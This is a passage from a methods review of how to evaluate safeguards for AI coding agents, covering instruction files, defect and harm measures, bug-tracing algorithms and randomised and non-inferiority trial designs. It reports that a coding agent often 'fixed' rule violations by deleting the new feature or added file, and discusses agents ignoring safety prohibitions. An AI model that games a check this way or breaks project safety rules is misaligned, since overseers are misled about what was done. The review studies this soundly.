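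Future trials of TDD instructions should at least record whether agents followed them. Without that record, a trial measures the effect of the prompt and not of TDD. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes giving an agent tests in advance from observing a test fail before the code exists.

### Instruction files

An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains standing guidance that an agent loads whenever it works on a project. It might list the commands for running tests, describe the folders, and include rules such as "never edit the payment records directly". An agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so the file saves developers from repeating themselves. Companies that make agents recommend these files, and more than 60,000 public projects on GitHub have one.

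*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) reported the first large test of instruction files. The test covered Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two models, and Qwen Code with a small open model. Each agent worked on 300 tasks from well-known projects, with and without an instruction file it had generated. Each also worked on 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects, with a generated file, with the developers' own file, and with no file.

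Generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files increased the cost by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The extra cost arose even though agents followed the files. They ran more tests, read more of the project and used the tools that the files recommended. For example, they used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help agents reach the relevant code faster, perhaps because an agent can search a project in seconds.

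Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 under three conditions: no instruction file, the full file from the start, and a set of shorter documents to consult when needed. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude solved 53% without a file and 56% in each of the other conditions. Codex solved 59% without a file, 57% with the full file and 53% with the shorter documents.

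The study's 288 runs cover only a few tasks, which each agent repeated three times per condition. Most tasks revealed little about the conditions because they were either so easy that the agent always succeeded or so hard that it always failed. Khatri estimates that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take 120 to 200 tasks, and that the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 points. Its result agrees with that of Gloaguen and colleagues but adds little evidence.

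Khatri's inspection of the failures is more useful. In the near misses, the agent usually had the information it needed but made a mistake in design or detail, which an instruction file can do little to prevent. For example, one agent built the required optimisation but introduced a bug in it.

### What defenders of instruction files can say

These results may not hold for the agents people use at the end of 2026, which are well ahead of the models tested, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Newer models may make better use of long instructions, but they are also better at working things out for themselves, which leaves less for an instruction file to add. The later study used newer models than the first and still found no gain, although it was too small to rule one out.

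Better-written instruction files might help, but the evidence for this is weak. Developers' files outperformed generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, and the result would not survive a Bonferroni correction, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125. Khatri included only projects whose files scored "good" or "excellent" on a checklist, and those files did not noticeably help either. Still, the evidence is strong enough to justify leaving out generated descriptions of the project, since they cost money and seem to do nothing.

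The strongest reply is that many instructions are not mainly meant to help solve benchmark tasks. One project's file in Khatri's study included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the file, 2.4 times with it, and 1.7 times with the same information in a separate document. Working time fell by about 24%. This unplanned analysis covers only five tasks, but the explanation is plausible, and measuring task success alone would have missed the benefit. Files may also help more in less common programming languages, because both studies used Python, which models already handle well.

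Safety rules are an even clearer case. Suppose the online shop's file forbids commands on the live database. An agent that fixes the duplicate charges passes the same tests whether or not it ran such commands. If agents broke this rule in 1% of tasks without the file and 0.2% with it, the file would prevent four fifths of the violations, but the share of solved tasks might not change. Even if researchers recorded every violation, they would expect only about 1.4 in 138 tasks without the file and 0.3 with it, far too few to detect the difference.

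Agents that readily use a recommended tool may still disobey a prohibition that gets in the way of the task. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, provides some evidence on project rules. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests. Most of the defects broke project rules, such as limits on which parts of a program may use which others. Claude Code, running one of three models, then had to review each pull request against the project's conventions and repair it. Working alone, it succeeded in 26% of runs with the smallest model, 46% with the middle one and 45% with the largest. When an external checker reported where each violation was and what the repair should achieve, the rates rose to 69%, 90% and 93%.

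Wynter works for the company that makes the checker, and the checker detected all 31 planted defects, though it is unlikely to detect every defect in general. The agents with the checker also received much more specific information, so the comparison shows how much it helps to point out a violation, not how well an instruction file works. Four of the ten projects had instruction files, and some of those covered the relevant rules, but Wynter did not test what happened without them.

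The choice of measure made a large difference here too. The largest model, working alone, removed the defects in 80% of runs, but in 44 of 125 runs it did so by deleting the new feature or a file that the pull request had added. Checking only whether the rule violation was gone would have counted those runs as successes. A test of an instruction file as a safeguard has to score both task completion and rule compliance, since counting only solved tasks would miss a broken safety rule. It also has to use tasks where breaking the rule is the easiest way to finish.

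## Measures of defects and harm

Serious harm is rare and hard to trace, so most studies of safeguards have measured something easier to count. The table lists the usual measures, from the least to the most direct indicators of harm.

| Measure | What it counts | Data needed | Commonest way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Approvals, review comments, comments marked as resolved | Logs from the review tool | Activity can rise without preventing any defects |
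| Code proxies | Test coverage, warnings, complexity | The code and a program that analyses it | The number can change while the defects stay the same |
| Seeded faults caught | Planted defects or dangerous actions that a check stops | Known faults, plus acceptable items for comparison | Planted faults differ from real ones |
| Escaped defects | Reverts, urgent fixes after release (hotfixes), later bug fixes | Project history that links each fix to the change that caused the defect | Researchers often trace a fix to the wrong change |
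| Incidents by severity | Outages, deleted data, leaked secrets | Reports of each loss, its size and its confirmed cause | Serious incidents are so rare that chance can decide the result |

A team can collect the first two within days, but an improvement in them is weak evidence that a safeguard prevents harm.

### Comments marked as resolved

Beko, a home appliance company, introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4 and later required the author of each pull request to label the reviewer's comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors marked 73.8% of 1,408 comments as "Resolved", which was supposed to mean that they had made the suggested change. This figure is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that AI reviews were highly useful at Beko.

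A "Resolved" label does not guarantee that the code changed. Developers marked about 1,040 comments as resolved, but the researchers counted only 157 commits after reviews. One commit can address several comments, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same pull requests. Still, the researchers acknowledged that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" without making the change.

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge, from later versions of the code, whether each review comment in 51 GitHub projects had led to a change. Between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments had, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of comments from people. Those projects used different tools from Beko's and did not have its labelling rule, so false labels may not explain the whole gap between these results and Beko's.

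Even if every label at Beko was accurate, the 73.8% does not show whether the comments concerned minor problems such as typos or serious ones such as double charges, whether people would have found the same problems, or how many defects the AI reviewer missed. Beko's developers gave middling answers to the first two questions in a survey, and nobody measured the number of missed defects.

The AI reviewer may also have changed how carefully people reviewed. After its introduction, human comments per pull request fell from 0.37 to 0.08 in one project and rose from 0.14 to 0.29 in another. A fall could mean that the AI reviewer had already made the obvious points, or that people had stopped looking. Comparing escaped defects with and without the AI reviewer would help distinguish these explanations.

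### Test coverage and other code proxies

Low test coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a test cannot detect a fault in a line it never runs, but it can run a line without checking that the result is correct. In the delivery charge example, tests for a £60 order and a £20 order run every line of the function, but both miss the wrong charge for an order of exactly £50.

In the best-known study of coverage, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured 31,000 test suites for five Java programs, according to *Silent Success* (2026). They controlled for suite size, because larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults, and found a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) quotes their conclusion: "High levels of coverage do not indicate that a test suite is effective."

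*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes two studies with more favourable results. In the first, coverage correlated moderately with effectiveness in one large system and strongly in another. In the second, fault detection rose significantly only once coverage was high. If that pattern is general, raising coverage from 40% to 60% may achieve little.

Coverage is a less useful measure of test quality when AI writes the tests, because models reach high coverage easily. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites had coverage close to 100%, but coverage correlated only weakly (0.11) with the mutation score, which is the share of small deliberate changes to the code that the tests detect. The number of tests was no better a guide, since suites with more tests had lower mutation scores.

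*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) used real bugs instead and found correlations below 0.5 across individual suites. The correlations were stronger when each model's results were averaged. Coverage may therefore help a team choose a model for writing tests, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular suite is good enough.

The link with defects in finished software is weaker still. In *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019), coverage of the code's statements had a correlation of −0.17 with defects. Squared, this means coverage explained about 3% of the variation. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) cites a large study that found no significant relationship between coverage and bugs found after release. However, teams may do their most thorough testing on the code they expect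 to break, which would hide some of the benefit.

Researchers sometimes call static analysis warnings defects, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) does when comparing AI-written code with human code. In Python code written by a DeepSeek model, 64,279 of the reported defects were warnings that a class had too few public methods, which no customer would notice. Warnings and complexity may still predict maintenance costs, which is a good reason to track them, as the Cursor study did, but not to count them as harm.

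### The same programs, graded with different tests

The choice of measure can even reverse a result. In *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting*, Uyaguari, Acuña and colleagues (2024) graded the same programs from the F-Secure experiment with two sets of hidden tests. Researchers wrote one set using their own judgement. They made the other by dividing the possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike and testing one input from each group.

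TDD appeared to raise quality by 21.9 points out of 100 when measured with the first set of tests, but to lower it by 12.8 points when measured with the second. Both results were statistically significant. Measuring coverage would not have revealed the problem, because both sets ran practically every statement.

All participants had used TDD for the bowling exercise and test-last development for the Mars rover exercise, and their programs were scored with two sets of tests. The bowling programs scored about 56 points higher on the first set than on the second, but the Mars rover programs scored only 21 points higher. TDD's apparent effect was therefore about 35 points larger when measured with the first set.

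The result also depended on how much the graders repaired programs that did not fit the tests, for example because a developer had named a function differently. With the first set of tests, TDD's advantage was 49.5 points without repairs, 21.9 after small repairs and 16.2 after more thorough ones. A second grader got similar results at each level, so agreement between graders does not show that a measure is sound.

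None of the papers on TDD experiments that Uyaguari and colleagues reviewed included the hidden tests, so readers cannot check how many other findings depend on those tests.

### Making seeded faults more realistic

Researchers can calculate a miss rate directly by seeding faults, but the rate depends heavily on which faults they plant, as the wide range of auto mode's miss rates showed.

A team can partly correct for this by weighting each kind of fault by how common it is in real work:

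expected catch rate = Σ (share of real faults of that kind × catch rate for that kind)

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it catches 55% of the faults. But automated tests may have removed most of the obvious faults before real code reaches the reviewer. If 90% of the remaining faults are subtle, the reviewer will catch only 27% of the faults that remain.

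To estimate those shares, the team needs records of real defects. Project history will not provide all of them because it omits errors that someone fixed before committing the code (*Between the Commits*, 2026).

### Tracing a fix to the change that caused the defect

A revert usually identifies the change it undoes. Other bug fixes rarely identify the change that caused the bug, so researchers have to infer it. One approach is to count every later bug fix in the same part of the code, but this includes many unrelated fixes, which is why He and colleagues needed a placebo test.

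The usual alternative is the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It has three steps:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, often from its message or a linked bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. Use the version history to find the commit that last changed each of those lines, and label it as the cause.

In the delivery charge example, the fix changes "above £50" to "£50 or more", and SZZ finds the commit that last changed that line before the fix. SZZ is right if that commit introduced the condition, but if somebody has since reformatted the line, basic SZZ wrongly labels the reformatting as the cause.

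Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, tested several methods of finding the commit that caused a bug. They used 79 bug fixes from Java projects, where the developers had named that commit, and removed those references before the test.

| Method | Share of labelled commits that were correct | Share of true causes found |
|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 28% | 66% |
| SZZ variant that chooses the most recent candidate | 54% | 47% |
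| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 77% | 78% |

Basic SZZ labelled 186 commits as causes of bugs, and 134 of these labels were wrong. Claude Code did much better, at about 17 cents per bug fix. It mostly read earlier commit messages and then inspected the promising commits, instead of tracing lines.

Some of the reference answers were also wrong. Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 cases in which Claude Code had disagreed with the reference answer at least once. Claude Code was wrong in six, the reference answer was wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous or incomplete. In four of those nine, one commit had introduced a hidden bug and a later commit had triggered it.

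After the researchers corrected or removed the problem cases, Claude Code's F1 score, which combines the two percentages in the table, rose from 0.77 to 0.94. The new score is probably too high, because the researchers did not look for errors in the cases where Claude Code had always matched the reference, and they removed the ambiguous cases, which also occur in real projects.

SZZ has a more basic problem with omissions. If a developer forgot to check for an empty order, the fix adds a check and deletes nothing, so SZZ has no old line to trace. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 279 artificial project histories. In the 14 omission and deletion cases where the fix only added code, no configuration flagged any commit as the cause.

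SZZ could bias studies of AI-written code because it can miss bugs that are fixed only by adding lines. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, found that such code frequently failed to handle unusual cases, and that the fix was often a small addition, such as a check for a missing value. If agents make more of these mistakes than people do, SZZ will make agents look better than they are. If agents reformat or reorganise more old code, SZZ may label them as the cause of other people's bugs. These errors have opposite effects, but they may not cancel out.

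### Telling AI-written code from human-written code

Researchers comparing AI-written with human-written code also need to know which is which. They usually rely on signs such as the account that opened a pull request or a line in the commit message that credits an agent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that a missing sign does not mean a person wrote the code, and that merging can remove the sign.

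Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, checked 200 supposedly human pull requests from a widely used dataset and found that 5.5% showed signs of AI writing. Another 21% came from automated accounts, such as programs that update dependencies. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the dataset's human pull requests mention help from an agent. Both figures for AI use are minimums, because developers may use AI without leaving any sign.

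Hidden AI use shrinks the measured difference in defect rates between AI-written and human-written changes. Suppose 6% of AI-written changes and 4% of human-written ones contain a defect. If 5.5% of the changes labeled human are really AI-written, the measured rate for that group is 4.1%, and the gap barely changes. If half are AI-written, the rate is 5%, and the measured gap is half the real one.

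Fixes to AI-written code are also hard to find by searching. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues searched commit messages for phrases such as "bug introduced by Copilot" and found 914 matches. After removing duplicates and unavailable commits, they judged 230 to be real examples and 485 to be false matches. The message "fix issues reported by Copilot", for instance, describes bugs that Copilot had found rather than caused.

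Labels like these can change a study's conclusion. Rahman and colleagues compared why developers later changed human code and code by the agent Devin. Simple keyword rules indicated a difference, but neither human labels nor language models confirmed this. When the researchers repeated five published analyses of AI-written code on one dataset, they could change each result by altering a single choice of method.

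A trial of a safeguard can avoid much of this difficulty because researchers have to record which changes went through the safeguard, but not who wrote every line.

### Rates and totals

A team using agents usually produces more changes, so its defect rate and its total number of defects can move in opposite directions. Suppose the online shop doubles its output and also introduces a new AI reviewer:

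| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share with an escaped defect | 4% | 3% |
| Escaped defects | 40 | 60 |

Each change is safer than before, but customers encounter 50% more defects. To keep the total at 40, the shop would have to halve its defect rate to 2%. Growth on this scale is realistic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the amount of code from regular contributors to open-source AI projects rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. With that much growth, defects per line would have to fall by about 65% to keep the total constant.

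The rate per change is more useful for judging the AI reviewer, because the reviewer may not have caused the extra output, while the total is more useful for deciding whether customers are better off. The rate can also fall without any improvement in the software. For example, it halves if an agent splits the same work into twice as many pull requests.

### Weighting by severity

Totals still treat every defect as equally bad. Suppose another safeguard halves the number of minor defects but lets through one more severe one. If a severe defect does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, the result is:

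| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minor defects (weight 1) | 40 | 20 |
| Severe defects (weight 100) | 2 | 3 |
| All defects | 42 | 23 |
| Weighted harm | 240 | 320 |

The number of defects falls by 45%, but harm rises by a third. Whether harm rises depends on the weight given to severe defects. If a severe defect is w times as bad as a minor one, harm is 40 + 2w before and 20 + 3w after. These are equal when w is 20, so harm falls if w is below 20 and rises if it is above. A team should therefore choose its weights before it sees the results, then check whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion.

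The extra severe defect could easily be due to chance. A team that averages two severe defects per period will have three or more in about 32% of periods even if nothing has changed. Weighting by severity makes the measure more relevant but less precise, because a few rare events dominate the total.

Severity scores are not always suitable as weights. If a team added up scores on Anthropic's scale, ten incidents with a score of 1 would count as much as leaking a company's entire source code. Even rough estimates of money lost, hours of outage or people affected make better weights.

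### Outages that people attribute to AI

In a 2026 survey, 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) presents this as evidence that AI-written code causes outages, but the survey recorded what the leaders believed. A research firm carried it out for Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits if companies worry about bugs (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026).

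The leaders could all be right even if AI-written code is no worse than human code and AI has not increased the number of outages. Suppose AI writes half of a company's code, both kinds are equally reliable, and the company has five incidents in six months. The chance that at least one incident involves AI-written code is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

A company's own investigations may be better evidence. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that internal Amazon material linked a series of serious outages partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon's engineers could inspect the changes involved, but the short quotations do not show how they determined the cause or how many outages human-written changes caused.

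To support a claim that AI caused an incident, a record would need at least:

- the loss, including how long it lasted and how many people it affected, with a severity rating from someone who does not know whether AI was involved
- the change or command that caused it, which engineers have confirmed by reproducing the failure or showing that undoing the change stops it
- evidence of what the agent wrote or did, such as a log of the session
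- the safeguards that the change or command went through, and what each one decided.

To show that AI increases incidents, the company would also need the same records for incidents without AI, and the number of changes made with and without AI. Engineers could still disagree about the cause of some incidents even when they agree on all the facts, such as when an agent's change triggers a bug that a person wrote years earlier.

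### A minimum set of outcomes

No single measure is enough for a trial of a safeguard. At a minimum, researchers should report:

- **Serious incidents**, listed individually with their severity.
- **Escaped defects**, both in total and per change. Every change needs the same follow-up period, such as 90 days, because older changes have had more time for their defects to appear. Someone should check a sample of the traced causes by hand.
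- **Misses and false alarms** on a realistic mixture of seeded faults and acceptable items.
- **Delay**, including both waiting time and the time people spend responding to the safeguard.
- **Workarounds**, such as turning the safeguard off, writing broad exceptions to it or merging without the required review.
- **Work completed**, because a safeguard could reduce defects simply by stopping people from getting anything done.

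Delay is easy to overlook when a tool seems popular. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the AI reviewer, although it fell by about half in one of the three projects. Some of the extra time may have gone into worthwhile fixes, but without data on escaped defects, nobody can tell whether they justified the delay.

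Workarounds can remove much of a safeguard's benefit. Suppose a check stops 90% of dangerous commands when it is on, but developers find it so irritating that they turn it off in a third of their sessions. If dangerous commands are equally common across sessions, the check will stop only 60% of dangerous commands overall. It will stop even fewer if developers turn it off mainly for complicated work on live systems, where the most serious accidents are likely.

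## Study designs for a safeguard and the case for testing before adoption

Besides choosing good measures, a team has to decide whose work to compare, how many changes to include, and whether to turn the safeguard on before the results are in. The quickest studies use artificial dangers, while the most realistic ones take months, so it makes sense to start with a quick study and continue only if the safeguard does well.

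### A sequence of studies

| Study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded-fault test | How many known faults a check catches, and how many acceptable items it blocks | Whether people will use the check properly |
| Trial with professionals on realistic work | Whether people pay attention to the safeguard, avoid it or slow down | Whether fewer defects reach customers |
| Randomised rollout | Whether escaped defects fall in ordinary work | Whether very rare incidents fall |
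| Monitoring after adoption | Whether performance changes, and which serious incidents occur | What would have happened without the safeguard |

A seeded-fault test may take only a few days, so it is a good way to weed out weak safeguards. Researchers can also use it to look for blind spots shared by the models that write and review code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting defects and vulnerabilities in realistic pull requests, then comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an independent one.

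An AI reviewer that catches 80% of planted defects in this test still prevents nothing if developers ignore its comments. A trial with professionals would show whether they do, if it lasted long enough for the novelty to wear off and bad changes were about as rare as in normal work. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, dangers were rare, but the testers were not working on their own projects.

A randomised rollout assigns the safeguard at random to some code changes or teams during normal work. Randomising individual changes takes less data than randomising teams, but the two groups can affect each other. If reviewers spend an extra hour on changes in the safeguard group, they have an hour less for the other group, which makes the safeguard look better than it is. Cluster randomisation, which assigns whole teams or repositories, mostly avoids this problem.

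### Recording exactly what a trial tested

A coding agent can change several times a week, even during a trial. It consists of a model and a harness, the software that manages the model's context, gives it tools and enforces permissions. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) cites a study of five harnesses that had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Across 35 releases of one harness, with the same model throughout, the amount of text processed per task rose by about 70%, but the agent solved no more tasks.

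Baltes and Treude's October 2026 audit covers 325 experiments on coding agents in 146 peer-reviewed papers. Researchers gave the exact version of every harness for only 15 experiments, gave the run dates for five, and shared a full record of every attempt for 31. They stated for only 27 experiments who, if anyone, answered the agent's requests, which is essential information in a study of permission prompts. Baltes and Treude used AI models to read the papers and did not check linked code, so some of the missing versions may be recoverable.

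In 115 of the experiments, at least one comparison changed the model and the harness together. If an agent with a permission gate also runs a newer model, nobody can tell whether the gate or the model made it safer.

Baltes and Treude plan to avoid this with a factorial experiment, which varies several features at once in a balanced way. They will add five features to one fixed harness: a permission gate, helper agents, a planning mode, a to-do list and a different method of shortening long conversations. Turning each feature on or off gives 32 combinations, of which they will test 16. A standard way to choose the 16 is to take every combination with an even number of features on. Each feature is then on in eight combinations and off in eight, so every run helps to estimate all five effects.

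The design also shows whether two features affect each other, for example whether a gate adds less when the user has already approved a plan. It assumes that interactions among three or more features are negligible. The planned outcomes are task success and cost, so the study will show how a permission gate affects those two. Testing whether the gate prevents harm would also require tasks that give the agent chances to do damage.

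Recording the model's name may not be enough to make a safeguard test reliable. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) compared a detailed review procedure with a one-sentence prompt. In the first experiment, the AI reviewer fully identified two of eight known defects with the procedure and none with the prompt. But both conditions shared one session, and the grader knew which condition had produced each result. With separate sessions and a blind grader, the procedure scored 6 of 24 and the prompt 5 of 24. In a preregistered test of 184 runs, the procedure did 7.3 percentage points worse on the main measure.

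The repeat with separate sessions also produced fewer findings per review than earlier runs under the same model name, and Kwon could explain only part of the drop. A team that compares this month's reviews with last month's could mistake such a change for the effect of a safeguard. Both groups in a trial should therefore work over the same period and receive any update on the same day.

### Meta's randomised safety trials

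*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials of this kind that Meta ran in late 2024. Meta had built a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a patch, so that the code's author can respond faster. The first trial was randomized and compared reviews without AI patches to reviews with patches from GPT-4o, to check that the tool did not slow anyone down.

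In the first trial, changes spent 5.5% longer in review (p = 0.029), and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. (The paper's text gives 5.5% for both.) Meta withdrew the tool, investigated, and found that reviewers had felt obliged to check the AI's patch before approving a change, although the patch was meant for the author. Meta then ran a second trial with the patches hidden from reviewers unless they chose to open them. Review did not slow significantly, and authors accepted the patches about as often as before.

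A before-and-after comparison could easily have missed a 5% slowdown, so the first trial was well worth running. The second trial does not rule out a slowdown that large. Reviewers spent 1.2% more time with the tool than without it (p = 0.66), which implies a 95% interval from about 4% less to 7% more. Neither trial counted defects. The reviewers' extra checking may have caught some bad patches, in which case the redesign removed a useful check along with the delay.

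### How many changes a trial needs

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the standard formula for the size of a two-group experiment. When the outcome is a proportion, such as the share of changes with an escaped defect, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the proportions without and with the safeguard. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power.

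| Improvement to detect | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| Seeded faults caught rise from 20% to 40% | 79 |
| Escaped defects fall from 4% to 3% of changes | 5,300 |
| The same fall, assigning teams with 100 changes each | 15,800 |
| Severe incidents fall from 2 to 1 per 10,000 changes | 235,000 |

In the online shop's imaginary trial of a better AI reviewer, escaped defects fell from 12.5% to 8.5%. The trial had 200 changes in each group but needed about 920.

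Assigning whole teams requires more changes because changes by one team tend to resemble each other. The multiplier is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of changes per team and ρ is the intra-team correlation, which measures this resemblance. With 100 changes per team and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. Even medical researchers often forget this. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed 85 reports of trials that assigned whole groups, and only 59 had allowed for it in their sample size.

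Collecting more changes from each team does little to reduce the number of teams needed. With 100 changes per team, the trial needs 158 teams in each group, or 15,800 changes. With 400 changes per team, it would still need 119 teams in each group, and no amount of extra data per team could bring this below about 106.

To detect a halving in the rate of severe incidents, a trial needs about 70 of them across both groups, whatever the rate, so the number of incidents matters more than the number of changes. One way to reach that number with fewer changes is to study only those most likely to cause severe incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes models at Meta that score each change's risk of causing a severe fault, so that the company can hold back the riskiest. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10%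 of changes and catching 60% of those that cause production incidents.

With a score that good, the incident rate among flagged changes would be 12 per 10,000 instead of 2, and each group would need only 39,000 changes. The trial would be cheaper because far fewer changes would have to go through the safeguard. But it would take longer, because a company would have to produce about 780,000 changes to get 78,000 risky ones, compared with 470,000 for the trial without the score.

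Many teams will see no severe incidents. If a team sees none in n changes, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the true rate at about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no incidents is 5%. A thousand changes without an incident are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 30 per 10,000. To rule out rates above 2 per 10,000, a team would need 15,000 changes without an incident, and it would still need a comparison group to attribute the result to the safeguard.

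### A trial of mandatory second review

Suppose several companies want to know whether agent-written changes need a second human reviewer. All their teams already require one reviewer. The companies pool 238 teams, group those with similar past defect rates, and randomly choose half of each group to require a second approval. The second reviewer does not see the first reviewer's comments before finishing.

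The trial lasts eight weeks, long enough for some of the initial enthusiasm to fade. At the company that doubled its pull requests, developers averaged 44 a month by April 2026. At that rate, a team of five would produce about 400 changes during the trial. With that many changes, the trial could detect a fall in escaped defects from 4% to 3%, which would mean the second reviewer catches a quarter of the defects that now get through.

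The main outcome is the share of submitted changes that lead to an escaped defect within 90 days. The study counts all submitted changes, including those never merged, because a second reviewer may stop some changes from merging, and the merged changes in the two groups would then not be comparable. The people who trace each defect to its cause do not know which teams had second review. The companies also report the other outcomes in the minimum set.

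Planting a few defects in both groups shows whether the first reviewer becomes less careful when a second reviewer will also look. An automatic block stops any planted defect from being merged if both reviewers miss it.

Some teams will skip the second review when they are busy. The main analysis still counts the changes that skipped it in the second-review group, because removing them would leave the calmer, more careful teams. If a fifth of the changes skip the review, the expected improvement falls from 1 percentage point to 0.8, and the trial needs about 60% more data.

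The companies should also decide in advance when to look at the results. If they checked every week and stopped at the first significant difference, they would find false benefits far more than 5% of the time. According to Schultzberg, the music service Spotify almost always uses group sequential tests, which divide the permitted rate of false positives among the planned looks. A run of severe incidents would justify stopping at any time.

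Finally, they have to decide what benefit would justify the extra work. If a second review takes 15 minutes and prevents one escaped defect per 100 changes, preventing each defect takes 25 hours of reviewing. That is easier to justify for a defect that charges a customer twice than for a misaligned button. Müller's experiment on pair programming suggests another comparison, in which the single reviewer gets the extra 15 minutes instead. This would need a third group of teams, but without it the trial cannot show whether any benefit comes from the second person or from the additional time.

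### Replacing one safeguard with another

A company that wants to replace a human reviewer with an AI may only need the AI to be not much worse, since it is cheaper and faster. An ordinary trial is a poor way to establish this, because studying too few code changes can produce "no significant difference" even if the AI is much worse.

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new safeguard is no worse than the old one, within a margin the company has fixed in advance. The AI reviewer passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in escaped defect rates (new minus old) lies below that margin. If the true rate is 4% with both safeguards and the margin is one percentage point, the trial needs about 6,000 changes in each group. Halving the margin raises that to about 24,000.

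Spotify applies such tests to guardrail metrics, which are outcomes that a new feature must not damage. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that a feature has to pass every guardrail, so each one adds a chance of rejecting a good feature by mistake. A harmless feature that faces five independent guardrails, each with 80% power, will pass them all only 33% of the time. A trial with guardrails for delay, false alarms and work completed has the same problem, so it must include more changes than the formula for a single outcome gives.

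Medicine has already run a trial much like the one software companies need. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a version in which AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings, much as escaped defects appear after release.

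There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set the margin at 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, so the AI passed, although the data are compatible with 18% more interval cancers.

The trial's results came out in a sensible order, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). An early analysis of 80,033 women found that detection had not fallen and that reading work was 44% lower. The next found that detection had risen from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, and only the last counted interval cancers. None measured deaths from breast cancer, which would have taken much longer.

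Another trial replaced one of the two radiologists with AI and compared both arrangements on the same patients, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The arrangement with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). A software company could copy this design by having a person and an AI review every change separately for a few weeks, then comparing what each would have let through. The design gives precise results from fewer changes, but it cannot show how people behave once they know the AI has taken over.

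A poor safeguard can easily pass a non-inferiority trial. If teams ignore their assigned safeguard, or researchers trace defects to the wrong changes, the two groups will look more alike. Such errors tend to hide a benefit in an ordinary trial, but in a non-inferiority trial they hide harm. The old safeguard must also be effective enough to serve as a standard. An action check that was no worse than the testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands could still miss most of them. Small losses within the margin also add up over successive replacements. If a company replaces a safeguard three times, and each replacement lets through one percentage point more defects than the last, escaped defects rise from 4% to 7% even though every replacement passed its trial.

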